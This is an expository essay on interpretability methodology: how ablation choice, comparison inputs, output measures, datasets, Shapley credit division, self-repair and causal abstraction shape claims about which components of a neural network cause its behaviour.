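Knowing the network's algorithm would not tell a researcher which alternative to use. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network whose weights come from a compiler instead of training, so its algorithm is known. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head uses the position of each character, which it receives through a direct connection from the input. If we zero that connection, the network loses the position information. If we replace the connection's value with its value from another text, nothing changes, because the position information is the same in every text. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under the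 first method but not the second.

Earlier researchers had faulted three automatic circuit-finding methods for missing part of the circuit. The methods used copied values or approximations to them, but the researchers had judged the results against the circuit that zeroing would require. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections, judged all three against the circuit for copied values, and found that each recovered it perfectly. They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task", since a researcher has to decide whether keeping track of position is part of the behaviour she wants to explain.

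### Comparison inputs and output measures

Copied values come from another input, and the choice of that input can change where a behaviour seems to happen. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) re-examined an influential claim that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers. In the original experiments, researchers took prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and added random noise to the subject's tokens. They then restored the MLP activations a few layers at a time to see which ones brought "Paris" back. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with replacing the subject, for example changing the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum, using 145 pairs of prompts. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, but with replacement the peak was barely visible. Across their tests, the peak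 was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

Part of the reason may be that noise does more than remove information. Zhang and Nanda also studied a smaller model, GPT-2 Small, as it completed sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which naturally continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already described a circuit for this task, in which "name mover" heads attend to a name and copy it. On intact prompts, these heads give "Mary" 58% of their attention. If an experimenter changes the second "John" to "Mary", the sentence is still ordinary, and the heads attend to "John" in much the same way. If she adds noise to that word instead, they give 26% of their attention to "Mary" and 21% to "John". If she then restores a component, she measures its effect in a network that has partly stopped working. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence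 tentative, and they don't claim that results from noise are wrong. For some arithmetic problems, replacing tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise.

The result also depends on which words the experimenter changes. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they changed the second "John", but almost every technique found all three when they changed the two names at the start of the sentence. They suggest that changing the second "John" traces which name is the answer or where it stands, while changing both opening names shows where the model processes the names themselves.

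An effect, like a cause, has to be defined relative to an alternative. GPT-2 Small has two heads that make the correct name less likely, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of them when they measured the probability of "Mary". On the altered prompt that probability was already only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Logits have no minimum, and Zhang and Nanda found both heads when they measured the difference between the two names' logits. They also prefer this measure because it ignores any head that favours all names equally. Such a head would help explain why the model says "Mary" rather than "the", but not why it says "Mary" rather than "John".

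Even the order of the arithmetic can change the result. Wang and colleagues measured their circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces what the full network does, by ablating everything outside it and checking how much of the full model's logit difference remained. They averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then calculated the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's, and reported 87%. Miller and colleagues found that calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a much higher score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. The averages are 2.5 and 2, which gives 80%, but the separate percentages are 50% and 200%, which average 125%. On a few real prompts the percentage was in the tens of thousands, so a circuit with a respectable average may fall short of the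 full model on some prompts and overshoot it on others.

Some choices are better than others. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole components, and Miller and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a set of connections should ablate connections. When they ablated connections at the text positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did. A faithful copy should prefer it about as strongly as the model does.

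### One circuit from two tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that the choice of dataset can mislead even when they use logit differences and matched prompts, as Zhang and Nanda recommend. Automatic methods usually estimate how much each connection matters on each prompt, average the estimates over the dataset and keep the top-ranked connections. The averaging assumes that the model handles every prompt the same way.

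To see what happens when it doesn't, Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks in equal parts. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the model reads, for example, that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and has to say what box D contains. They scored a circuit *C* by

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*G*) − *m*(∅))

where *m* is the logit difference, *G* is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than having no circuit at all. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, with each circuit limited to the top 5% of connections.

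| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is faithful to both tasks because it contains much of both single-task circuits. Of its connections, 28% appear in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who had seen only the mixed circuit and its scores might have concluded that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks. The mixed circuit also scores higher than the entity-binding circuit on entity binding, so the method had not found the best 5% of connections for that task.

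A dataset for a single task may accidentally contain a mixture similar to that of addition and boxes. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four familiar tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, then tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Each circuit worked on the other's variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

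Their remedy is to group prompts on which the same connections seem to matter before looking for circuits, and to treat the groups as hypotheses about where the mechanisms differ. That caution seems right, because the evidence for separate mechanisms is uneven. Pairs that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45 in their connections, not much below the 0.54 for pairs that worked in both. A circuit limited to 5% of connections may also fail on a new variant because the cut-off excluded connections that matter more there, even if the model uses the same mechanism throughout.

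### A dormant pathway

Researchers often patch a direction in activation space instead of whole neurons, and they may search automatically for whichever direction has the effect they want. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this search can find a direction that the network does not ordinarily use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden units:

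(*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The number seems to travel through *h*₃, because the output ignores *h*₁, and *h*₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose we run the network on 1, which gives activations (1, 0, 1), and then patch in activations from a run on 5, along the direction that raises *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally. The patch sets *h*₁ + *h*₂ to 5, its value in the other run, and leaves *h*₁ − *h*₂ and *h*₃ unchanged. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching *h*₃ would have given the same output, but this patch did so without changing *h*₃. It used the variation in *h*₁, which doesn't affect the output, to activate *h*₂, which is normally 0. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway.

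Makelov and colleagues report the same pattern in GPT-2 Small's task with names. An automatic search found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode which of the two names came first. They scored each patch by how much it reduced the model's preference for the right name, with 100% meaning the preference was gone. Patching that single direction scored 46.7%, but patching the entire layer scored −8%. When they removed the part of the direction that later weights map to zero, the score fell to 13.5%. Under the same test, the score for a direction they found in the running list of numbers between layers fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

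Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend the search method, which some of them had developed. They reject the word "illusion" because they think a successful patch reveals something about how the network represents information, even if later weights ignore part of the direction. They also argue that *h*₃, the one unit that everyone trusts, would fail the test. Removing the part of the *h*₃ direction that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by their calculation, patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

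But this figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Makelov and colleagues define patching for a direction of length 1, and if we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the output is 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would increase the discrepancy, but here it removes it. The test still doesn't distinguish *h*₃ from the misleading direction in the toy network, because both pass. The output depends only on 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, so removing the part of either direction that doesn't affect the output leaves the same direction.

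For GPT-2, the dispute is partly about how to measure a patch's effect on the output. Wu and colleagues point out that the patch in the MLP layer made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to the same signal. In their view, a component is therefore important if patching it removes nearly half of the model's preference for the correct name, even if that rarely changes the answer by itself.

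Both sides agree on what the patched network outputs, but not on what this implies about the network when nobody intervenes. No input produces (3, 2, 1), but the same is true of (1, 0, 5), the result of patching *h*₃, so this objection isn't enough. A better objection is that *h*₂ never carries anything in a normal run. But Makelov and colleagues concede that the toy example depends on treating the three units as the network's real parts. If we rotated the axes, the misleading direction would look like the true channel. They note that in a real model, a similar redescription would have to combine activations from different components.

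The best evidence from Makelov and colleagues seems to be the poor result from patching the whole MLP layer. A defender of the patch could reply that the layer carries the information along two directions whose effects normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this describes the same mathematics, but they find it implausible as an account of the model, because almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair of directions.

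### Matching the claim to the experiment

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should say exactly which causal question they have answered. They classify these questions using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The bottom rung covers association, the middle rung covers what happens when someone intervenes, and the top rung covers what would have happened in a particular case if someone had intervened.

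Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusals, a researcher can claim that refusal can be read off that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, she can claim that the change has this effect on the prompts she tested, but not that she has found *the* refusal mechanism. A question on the top rung would be which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that had tricked it into complying.

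In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported. They inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", but some researchers may mean less by these verbs than Joshi and colleagues assumed.

They consider claims on the top rung largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for claims about particular activations, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. The problem is more serious for claims about concepts. To find out whether a model would have refused a request if it had recognised the request as harmful, she has to know what change in the model's activations would count as recognising the harm.

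The ladder puts Yavuz's two results on the same rung, because zeroing neurons and replacing their values are both interventions. To distinguish the results, a researcher also has to state the exact quantity she wants to estimate and the set of changes she is considering, which Joshi and colleagues call the intervention class.

Once a researcher has stated her choice of intervention and data, her claim is no longer relative. But it is also narrower, and it does not settle the unqualified question of whether the neurons cause the model's answer. Two researchers who state different choices still reach different conclusions.

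The narrower claim is also less useful to an engineer who wants to predict what the neurons will do on untested questions. Combining results from several methods can recover some of that usefulness. Together, Yavuz's two results suggest that the margin depends on a steady signal from the neurons. This description accounts for both results, so it does not depend on preferring either method. It still depends on Yavuz's choice of neurons, questions and output measure, and a different experiment might reveal something that neither zeroing nor replacement could.

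Joshi and colleagues compare this situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. An investigator can't tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them, but she can by bringing a magnet close. Her findings depend on whether she has a magnet, although the filings differed before she tested them.

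## Singling out one cause and dividing credit

Suppose a researcher has settled on her prompts, replacement values and output measure, and has tested every combination of two components, A and B. She knows what the network does with both of them, with either one alone and with neither. That is everything she can learn by switching A and B on and off, but it may not entitle her to say that A is *the* cause of the answer, or that A does most of the work. The difficulty arises even in two very simple cases:

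| Components left working | Output in the redundant case | Output in the joint case |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 4 | 0 |
| B only | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

In the redundant case either component is enough, and in the joint case the network needs both. Removing A from the full network doesn't change performance in the redundant case and lowers it by 4 in the joint case. The researcher could instead start with both components ablated and restore A, which raises performance by 4 in the redundant case and doesn't change it in the joint case. So A appears to matter only in the joint case under the first method, and only in the redundant case under the second.

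The drops in output from removing each component also don't add up to the original output. In the joint case, the output is 4, and removing either A or B alone lowers it by 4, so the drops sum to 8. Benson-Tilsen has this kind of case in mind when he denies that control is conserved.

### Dividing an effect into shares

The Shapley value does add up. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. For a network, it is the average amount that a component adds when we switch the components on one at a time, taken over every possible order. With two components there are two orders, so

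Shapley value of A = ½ × (gain when A comes first) + ½ × (gain when A comes second)

This gives ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 in the redundant case and ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 in the joint case. B also gets 2 in each case, and the shares total 4.

A has a score of 2 in both cases, although the cases are opposites. An engineer who wants to stop the behaviour has to remove both components in the redundant case but only one of them, either one, in the joint case, and she can't tell from the score which case she has. She would also need a measure of how the components interact, such as the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither, which is −4 in the redundant case and 4 in the joint case.

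Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable members must get equal shares, a member who never makes a difference must get nothing, and when two games are combined, each member's share must be the sum of its shares in the separate games. These conditions describe a fair way to divide winnings, and nothing about a network's operation requires anyone to divide its output, so the rule's uniqueness does not show that the share is a fact about the network.

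The shares also depend on how many components the researcher counts. Suppose she discovers that B consists of two neurons, both needed for B to work, and lists them separately. A's share falls from 2 to 1.33 in the joint case and rises to 2.67 in the redundant case, although nothing in the network has changed.

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the biologist Richard Lewontin raised a more basic objection to dividing credit, writing about genes and environments. He says that if two men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. We can say how much of a particular result each cause produced only when the causes act independently.

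Geneticists had tried to avoid this problem by asking how much of the *variation* in a population was due to each cause. Lewontin replied that this is a different question, whose answer depends on which genes and environments are common. In the joint case, suppose A is active on half of the prompts in a dataset and B, independently, on 90% of them. A standard analysis of variance attributes 82% of the variation in the output to A, 9% to B and 9% to their interaction. If the researcher switches to a dataset in which A is active on 90% of prompts and B on half, the analysis attributes 82% to B and 9% to A, even though the network works in the same way.

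Lewontin thought biologists should study the norm of reaction, a table of outcomes for every combination of genotype and environment. The table of outputs for A and B is a small version of this. He allowed one exception, when effects simply add. If A alone gave 1, B alone gave 3 and both gave 4, A would add 1 with or without B, and every method would give A the same share.

He also admitted that nobody can measure the norm of reaction for complex human traits, because researchers can't raise the same genotype in many different environments. Interpretability researchers can rerun the same network as often as they like, so they have less excuse for relying on shares alone. They still can't test every combination of neurons when there are many neurons. Goodfire's 18 "Lion King" neurons have 262,144 combinations, which someone could test on a single riddle, but 100 neurons have about 10³⁰.

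Even partial tables for real networks can be hard to interpret. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked two attention heads in a tiny language model, Pythia-14M, during training. Both attended to words that settle the meaning of an ambiguous word. Early in training, ablating both heads damaged the layer's representations much more than ablating either alone. By the end, ablating one of them did nearly as much damage as ablating both. The early result could mean that each head compensated for the loss of the other, but ablating two heads with separate functions would also do more damage than ablating either alone. The result would show redundancy only if the damage from ablating both exceeded the *sum* of the damage from ablating each separately.

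Restoring components raises a similar problem. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) examined 54 sets of attention heads whose removal impaired a model's language. With a set removed, the models answered a median of 4 out of 15 test items correctly. Restoring the most helpful single head among those tested raised this to 5.5, and restoring the whole set raised it to 8. This pattern fits the joint case, in which one component is little use without the others, but many small, independent contributions could also have produced it, because most of the sets contained more than eight heads.

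### Why people pick out one cause

Many philosophers have thought that singling out one cause is arbitrary. John Stuart Mill argued in 1843 that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it. If a man eats a certain dish and dies, people blame the dish, though he might have survived with a different constitution. David Lewis wanted his theory to cover everything that counts as a cause, and he set aside the "principles of invidious discrimination" by which people choose among causes.

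Germund Hesslow suggested in 1988 that the choice is less arbitrary than it looks, because people usually have a comparison in mind. The head that recovers "drawer" is a good answer if the researcher is comparing two prompts, but she should cite the weights if she is asking why this model answers correctly while an untrained one produces nonsense.

People often compare what happened with what is normal. Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection* (2026) takes an example from the psychological literature in which a secretary runs out of pens and can't take down an important message. A staff member and a faculty member had each taken a pen, but only staff were allowed to. People tend to say that the faculty member caused the problem, even though it wouldn't have happened unless both had taken pens. Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argued in 2009 that such judgements are useful in practice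 because they identify the factor it would be best to change.

According to Woodward, experiments have found a regular pattern. When an outcome needs both factors, people select the more unusual one. When either factor would have been enough, they select the more usual one. Thomas Icard and colleagues proposed a measure in 2017 that predicts both results:

strength of C = P(C is off) × necessity + P(C is on) × sufficiency

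Here necessity is the probability that switching C off would have prevented the outcome, and sufficiency is the probability that switching C on, where it had been off, would produce it. Suppose A is active on 10% of prompts and B on 90%, and that both are active on the prompt in question. The measure then gives these values:

| | Joint case | Redundant case |
|---|---|---|
| A (active on 10% of prompts) | 0.99 | 0.10 |
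| B (active on 90% of prompts) | 0.19 | 0.90 |

So if interpretability researchers judge as the participants did, they will call A the cause in the joint case and B the cause in the redundant case, although A and B have equal Shapley values in both. They would also reverse their verdicts if A were common and B rare in the dataset. The experiments that Woodward reviews concern everyday situations, so it is unknown whether researchers judge this way.

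Woodward thinks the pattern is often reasonable. In the joint case B is usually active already, so someone who wants the output should switch on A. In the redundant case, someone who wants to prevent the output on future prompts will usually achieve more by removing B. But people don't follow this reasoning consistently. In one experiment, participants watched animations in which a ball needed to be hit by two others to go through a gate. When barriers stopped both of those balls, Icard's measure predicted that participants would blame the barrier that usually stopped its ball, but they chose each barrier equally often.

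This dependence on goals doesn't worry Woodward. He thinks people can agree about which factors made a difference even if they disagree about which one to select. Once someone specifies a goal, it is often an objective matter which factor best serves it. That is a good defence of a claim such as "A is the best component to edit if you want to produce this output". But "A is the cause" doesn't specify a goal, so the table alone isn't enough to determine whether it is true.

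A similar problem affects the choice between "caused" and "allowed". In *Productive causation and compositionality*, Quillien, Bramley and Lucas describe a girl who throws a rock at a bottle while a boy in its path decides not to catch it. The bottle would have survived if either of them had acted differently, yet people say that her throw caused it to break and that his inaction only allowed it to. Quillien and colleagues suggest that people imagine removing each child from the scene. The bottle would still break without the boy, but not without the girl. In their experiments, varying the outcome of such a removal affected which verb people chose, even when the effects of changing each factor stayed the same.

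A network could contain a similar pair of components. One head might add "drawer" to the running list of numbers, while another blocks a third head that would have suppressed "drawer". Ablating either of the first two heads would remove the answer, but the second seems only to allow it. To tell these two roles apart, a researcher has to examine the third head as well.

### An attention head and a bias term

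Woodward has also described features of causal relations that might let us rank causes without appeal to anyone's goals. One is stability, the extent to which a relation continues to hold when background conditions change. Another is specificity, or how finely the effect depends on the cause. A radio's tuning dial is a more specific cause of what we hear than its on-off switch, because different settings of the dial produce different programmes.

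These features seem to explain why interpretability researchers would rather cite the head that recovers "drawer" than a bias term, which is a set of numbers that a network learns in training and adds to its calculations whatever the input. Suppose the network outputs only nonsense without a particular bias term. Ablating that term would lose the answer "drawer", just as ablating the head would. But suppose a researcher also patches the head with its activity from each of eight prompts about different containers, and the model names the corresponding container each time. Her choice of patch then determines which of eight answers appears, which information theory counts as 3 bits of control. Switching the bias term on and off provides at most 1 bit.

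Biologists make a similar distinction between instructive and permissive causes. If a protein triggers the growth of an entire body part as a switch might, they say that it merely permits the growth. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) explores Woodward's suggestion that specificity can clarify this distinction. By that standard, the head is instructive and the bias term is permissive.

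However, the ranking depends on which values the researcher considers. If the bias term feeds directly into the scores for the next token, she could make the model output any word by raising that word's entry far enough. The bias term would then be at least as specific as the head. She can rule this out by considering only values that occur without intervention, because the bias term has only one such value. That restriction makes sense if she wants to know why the model's answers vary, but an engineer who plans to edit the bias term has no reason to accept it.

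Stability favours the bias term, because removing it spoils every answer, whereas removing the head matters only when the model has to recover an earlier word. Neither feature depends on anyone's interests, but somebody still has to decide which feature matters more. No feature of the on-off table can distinguish A from B, because swapping their names leaves both columns unchanged.

### When other components compensate

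The table for the redundant case also leaves out whether B does anything while A is working. A and B might both push up the output, which is capped at 4, or B might stay inactive and act only when A fails. This difference affects most people's causal judgements. If two children throw rocks at a bottle and one rock gets there first, people say the first rock broke it. Woodward cites unpublished experiments with simulated collisions in which people gave the successful cause the highest possible rating and the other potential cause zero, regardless of how common each one was.

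Researchers call it "self-repair" when other components make up for an ablated one, as backup attention heads do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. Its direct effect was how much its output by itself raised the score of the model's preferred next token. Its total effect was how much that score fell when they ablated the layer and let everything after it respond.

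McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large, because an ablation might also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the preferred token. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower that token's score, also lowered it less. They described the network as actively repairing itself, although the repair was usually only partial.

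Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing has to switch on. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for over half of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues then varied the core's signal gradually and measured how other components responded. They expressed each change as a dose,

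λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

where *v* is the value they wrote in, *m* is the midpoint between the core's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. A dose of 1 leaves the core as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the core its partner's value. If the two activations are 5 and 1, zeroing the neuron is a dose of −1.5, so it doesn't merely remove the signal but reverses it.

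For doses λ between 1 and −1, the contribution *E* of a typical later component followed a straight line, *E* = *o* + γλ, with *o* and γ fixed. If *o* is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model (λ = 1), which works against the right answer, and 1 when the core's signal is gone (λ = 0). The component opposes the core to the same degree throughout this range, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. A researcher who saw only the results at 1 and 0 might conclude instead that it was a backup that became active when the core's signal was lost.

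A backup that switched on only when the core failed would stay level and then rise, instead of following a line. Lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of the 81 components they tested downstream of a core, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. On the task with names in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the same rule, all as counterweights.

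This is good evidence that some apparent repair is steady opposition that weakens when its target does, but not yet that all repair works this way. The main experiments used one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, which may have made counterweights easier to find. Three of the ten heads in GPT-2 Small did not follow the rule. Another network could still have a silent backup, which a researcher would have to look for by recording the suspected component before and after the ablation.

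The question "how much does the core contribute?" has two correct answers when a counterweight offsets part of the core's effect. Suppose the core adds 5 to the score of the right answer and a counterweight subtracts 2, leaving 3. If an engineer removes the core's signal and the counterweight's contribution also falls to 0, the score drops to 0. The core's direct effect is 5, but its total effect is 3. Woodward treats total effects and effects along a single path as answers to different causal questions. An engineer deciding whether to delete the core needs the total effect, and a researcher describing what the core adds in an ordinary run should report the direct effect.

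## When a network implements an algorithm

A researcher who has measured the direct and total effect of every component may still want to say what the components do together. If she says that the model finds the earlier word and then copies it, she is claiming that the model runs an algorithm. Chalmers thought a system runs an algorithm only if the causal relations among its parts mirror those among the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues make this idea precise with causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if it is a simpler causal model and the effects of interventions on it match the effects of the corresponding interventions on the network.

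### One task, two causal models

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each. A mechanism is a function that computes a variable's value from the values of others. The simplest interventions replace a mechanism with a constant. A researcher can describe both a program and a network this way, which lets her compare them.

Geiger and colleagues' main example is the puzzle that asks whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be 1 for a diamond and 0 for a square, while *x*₃ and *x*₄ again stand for the faces. An obvious algorithm compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then compares the results:

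*B*₁ = 1 if *x*₁ = *x*₂, otherwise 0

*B*₂ = 1 if *x*₃ = *x*₄, otherwise 0

*C* = 1 if *B*₁ = *B*₂, otherwise 0

The answer is yes if *C* is 1. The small network for this task has four neurons in its first hidden layer. Two of them, *h*₃ and *h*₄, deal with the faces, as described earlier, and the other two do the same for the shapes:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

At most one neuron in each pair is active, so *h*₁ + *h*₂ is the size of the difference between the shapes, |*x*₁ − *x*₂|, which we can call *a*. Similarly, *h*₃ + *h*₄ is the difference between the faces, *b*. The second hidden layer computes max(0, *a* − *b*), max(0, *b* − *a*), *a* and *b*. The output neuron adds the first two of these, which gives |*a* − *b*|, and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

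*y* = max(0, |*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*))

If *y* is 0 the network's answer is yes, and if *y* is above 0 its answer is no. Here are three inputs:

| Shapes | Faces | *a* | *b* | *y* | Network | *B*₁ | *B*₂ | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two diamonds | Two smiles | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond, square | Smile, frown | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two diamonds | Smile, frown | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |

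The network and the algorithm give the same answers on these three inputs and on the other thirteen. But a network that worked differently could also give the right answers, so the researcher has to intervene. She runs the network on the third input, where the answer is no, and patches in *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the second input, where they are 1 and 0. This makes *a* and *b* both 1 and *y* 0, and the network's answer changes to yes. The corresponding intervention on the algorithm sets *B*₁ to 0, its value on the second input. Since *B*₂ is already 0, *C* becomes 1, and the algorithm's answer also changes to yes.

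To state the general requirement, let τ be a map from states of the network *N* to states of the algorithm *A*, and let ω be a map from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention *i* in some chosen set,

τ(Run(*N* with *i*)) = Run(*A* with ω(*i*))

The researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or she can translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. Both procedures must produce the same state of the algorithm.

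In this example the maps come from grouping neurons. The pair *h*₁ and *h*₂ corresponds to *B*₁, the pair *h*₃ and *h*₄ to *B*₂, and *y* to *C*. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) shows that any such grouping combines three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others, and merging values. Here the researcher ignores the second hidden layer, merges *h*₁ with *h*₂, and treats (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same value, because both mean that the shapes differ. Grouping also specifies where each of the algorithm's variables is in the network, which, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out, the requirement that interventions match does not do on its own.

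The claim that this network implements the algorithm is true only for a stated set of inputs and interventions. Geiger and colleagues' definition requires a match only for values that some input produces. No input makes both *h*₁ and *h*₂ active, so the definition does not count it as a failure if the network goes wrong when both are set to 1. *B*₁ is 1 when the two neurons are equal, so this setting would seem to mean "the shapes match", but if the faces also match, *a* is 2, *y* is 0.02, and the output is wrongly no. The claim would also fail if *x*₁ to *x*₄ could be any real numbers, because the network would then give a wrong answer whenever both pairs differed but one difference was less than about 0.5% of the other.

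### New variables for old

Geiger and colleagues designed this network by hand, and trained networks are rarely so tidy. When Geiger and other collaborators trained a network on a version of the same task, they found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but they found a match after rotating the axes of the activation space.

A rotation can help because a network may spread two variables over the same neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations *p* and *q*, where *p* + *q* shows whether the shapes match and *p* − *q* shows whether the faces match. Patching either neuron disturbs both variables. If the researcher describes the neurons by their sum and difference instead, she can change one variable without changing the other. Geiger and colleagues call this kind of redescription a translation. It has to be reversible, so it loses no information about the network, whereas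 grouping is meant to discard some.

They then propose a principle called "No Computation without Abstraction", which holds that a system implements an algorithm only if translating the system's variables and then grouping them can yield the algorithm. The name alludes to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation", but they leave open whether implementation also requires the system's states to represent the right things. As stated, the principle gives only a necessary condition and sets no limit on how complicated the translation may be.

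### A circuit that skips a step

Geiger and colleagues use a circuit called *M*\* to show why that might be a problem. It has the same four inputs as the algorithm and always gives the same answer, but its inner variables are different:

*D*₁ = 1 if *x*₁ = *x*₂, otherwise 0

*D*₂ = the final answer, computed in one step from all four inputs

*C* = *D*₂

No variable in *M*\* records whether the faces match. *D*₁ records whether the shapes match, but it has no effect, since *C* depends only on *D*₂. However, we can translate *M*\* into the original algorithm by setting *B*₁ to *D*₁ and *B*₂ to 1 if *D*₁ = *D*₂ and 0 otherwise. This gives *B*₂ the right value on every input, because if the shapes match, the answer is yes exactly when the faces match, and if the shapes differ, the answer is yes exactly when the faces differ. The translation is reversible, so *M*\* meets the condition for implementing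 the algorithm.

The translation looks contrived when we try to intervene. Setting *B*₁ to 1 in the algorithm treats the shapes as matching, so the answer then depends only on the faces. Setting *D*₁ to 1 in *M*\* changes nothing. To get the same effect, the researcher must also replace the mechanism of *D*₂ with one that checks only whether the faces match, which adds a comparison that *M*\* lacked. Geiger and colleagues' framework allows this because it counts replacing one mechanism with another as an intervention, provided that the interventions are modular, which requires, for example, that she can set *B*₁ and *B*₂ separately and in either order.

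They acknowledge that many people will deny that *M*\* implements the algorithm. A stricter standard for grouping variables wouldn't support that denial. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) proposes one, which roughly requires that no mechanism in the detailed system do the work of two separate mechanisms in the algorithm. But translating *M*\* produces the algorithm itself, which trivially passes any test of whether it matches the algorithm. Excluding *M*\* therefore requires restricting the translation.

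### Any network, any algorithm

*M*\* is an artificial example, but real networks have the same problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any reversible translation of each layer, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network whenever five conditions hold:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and of digital images.
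2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead the rest of the network to give it.
4. The network is big enough to assign a separate neuron to each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task that the algorithm solves.

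These conditions are not very demanding. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly meet the second condition when their weights are first set at random, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models can produce practically every token.

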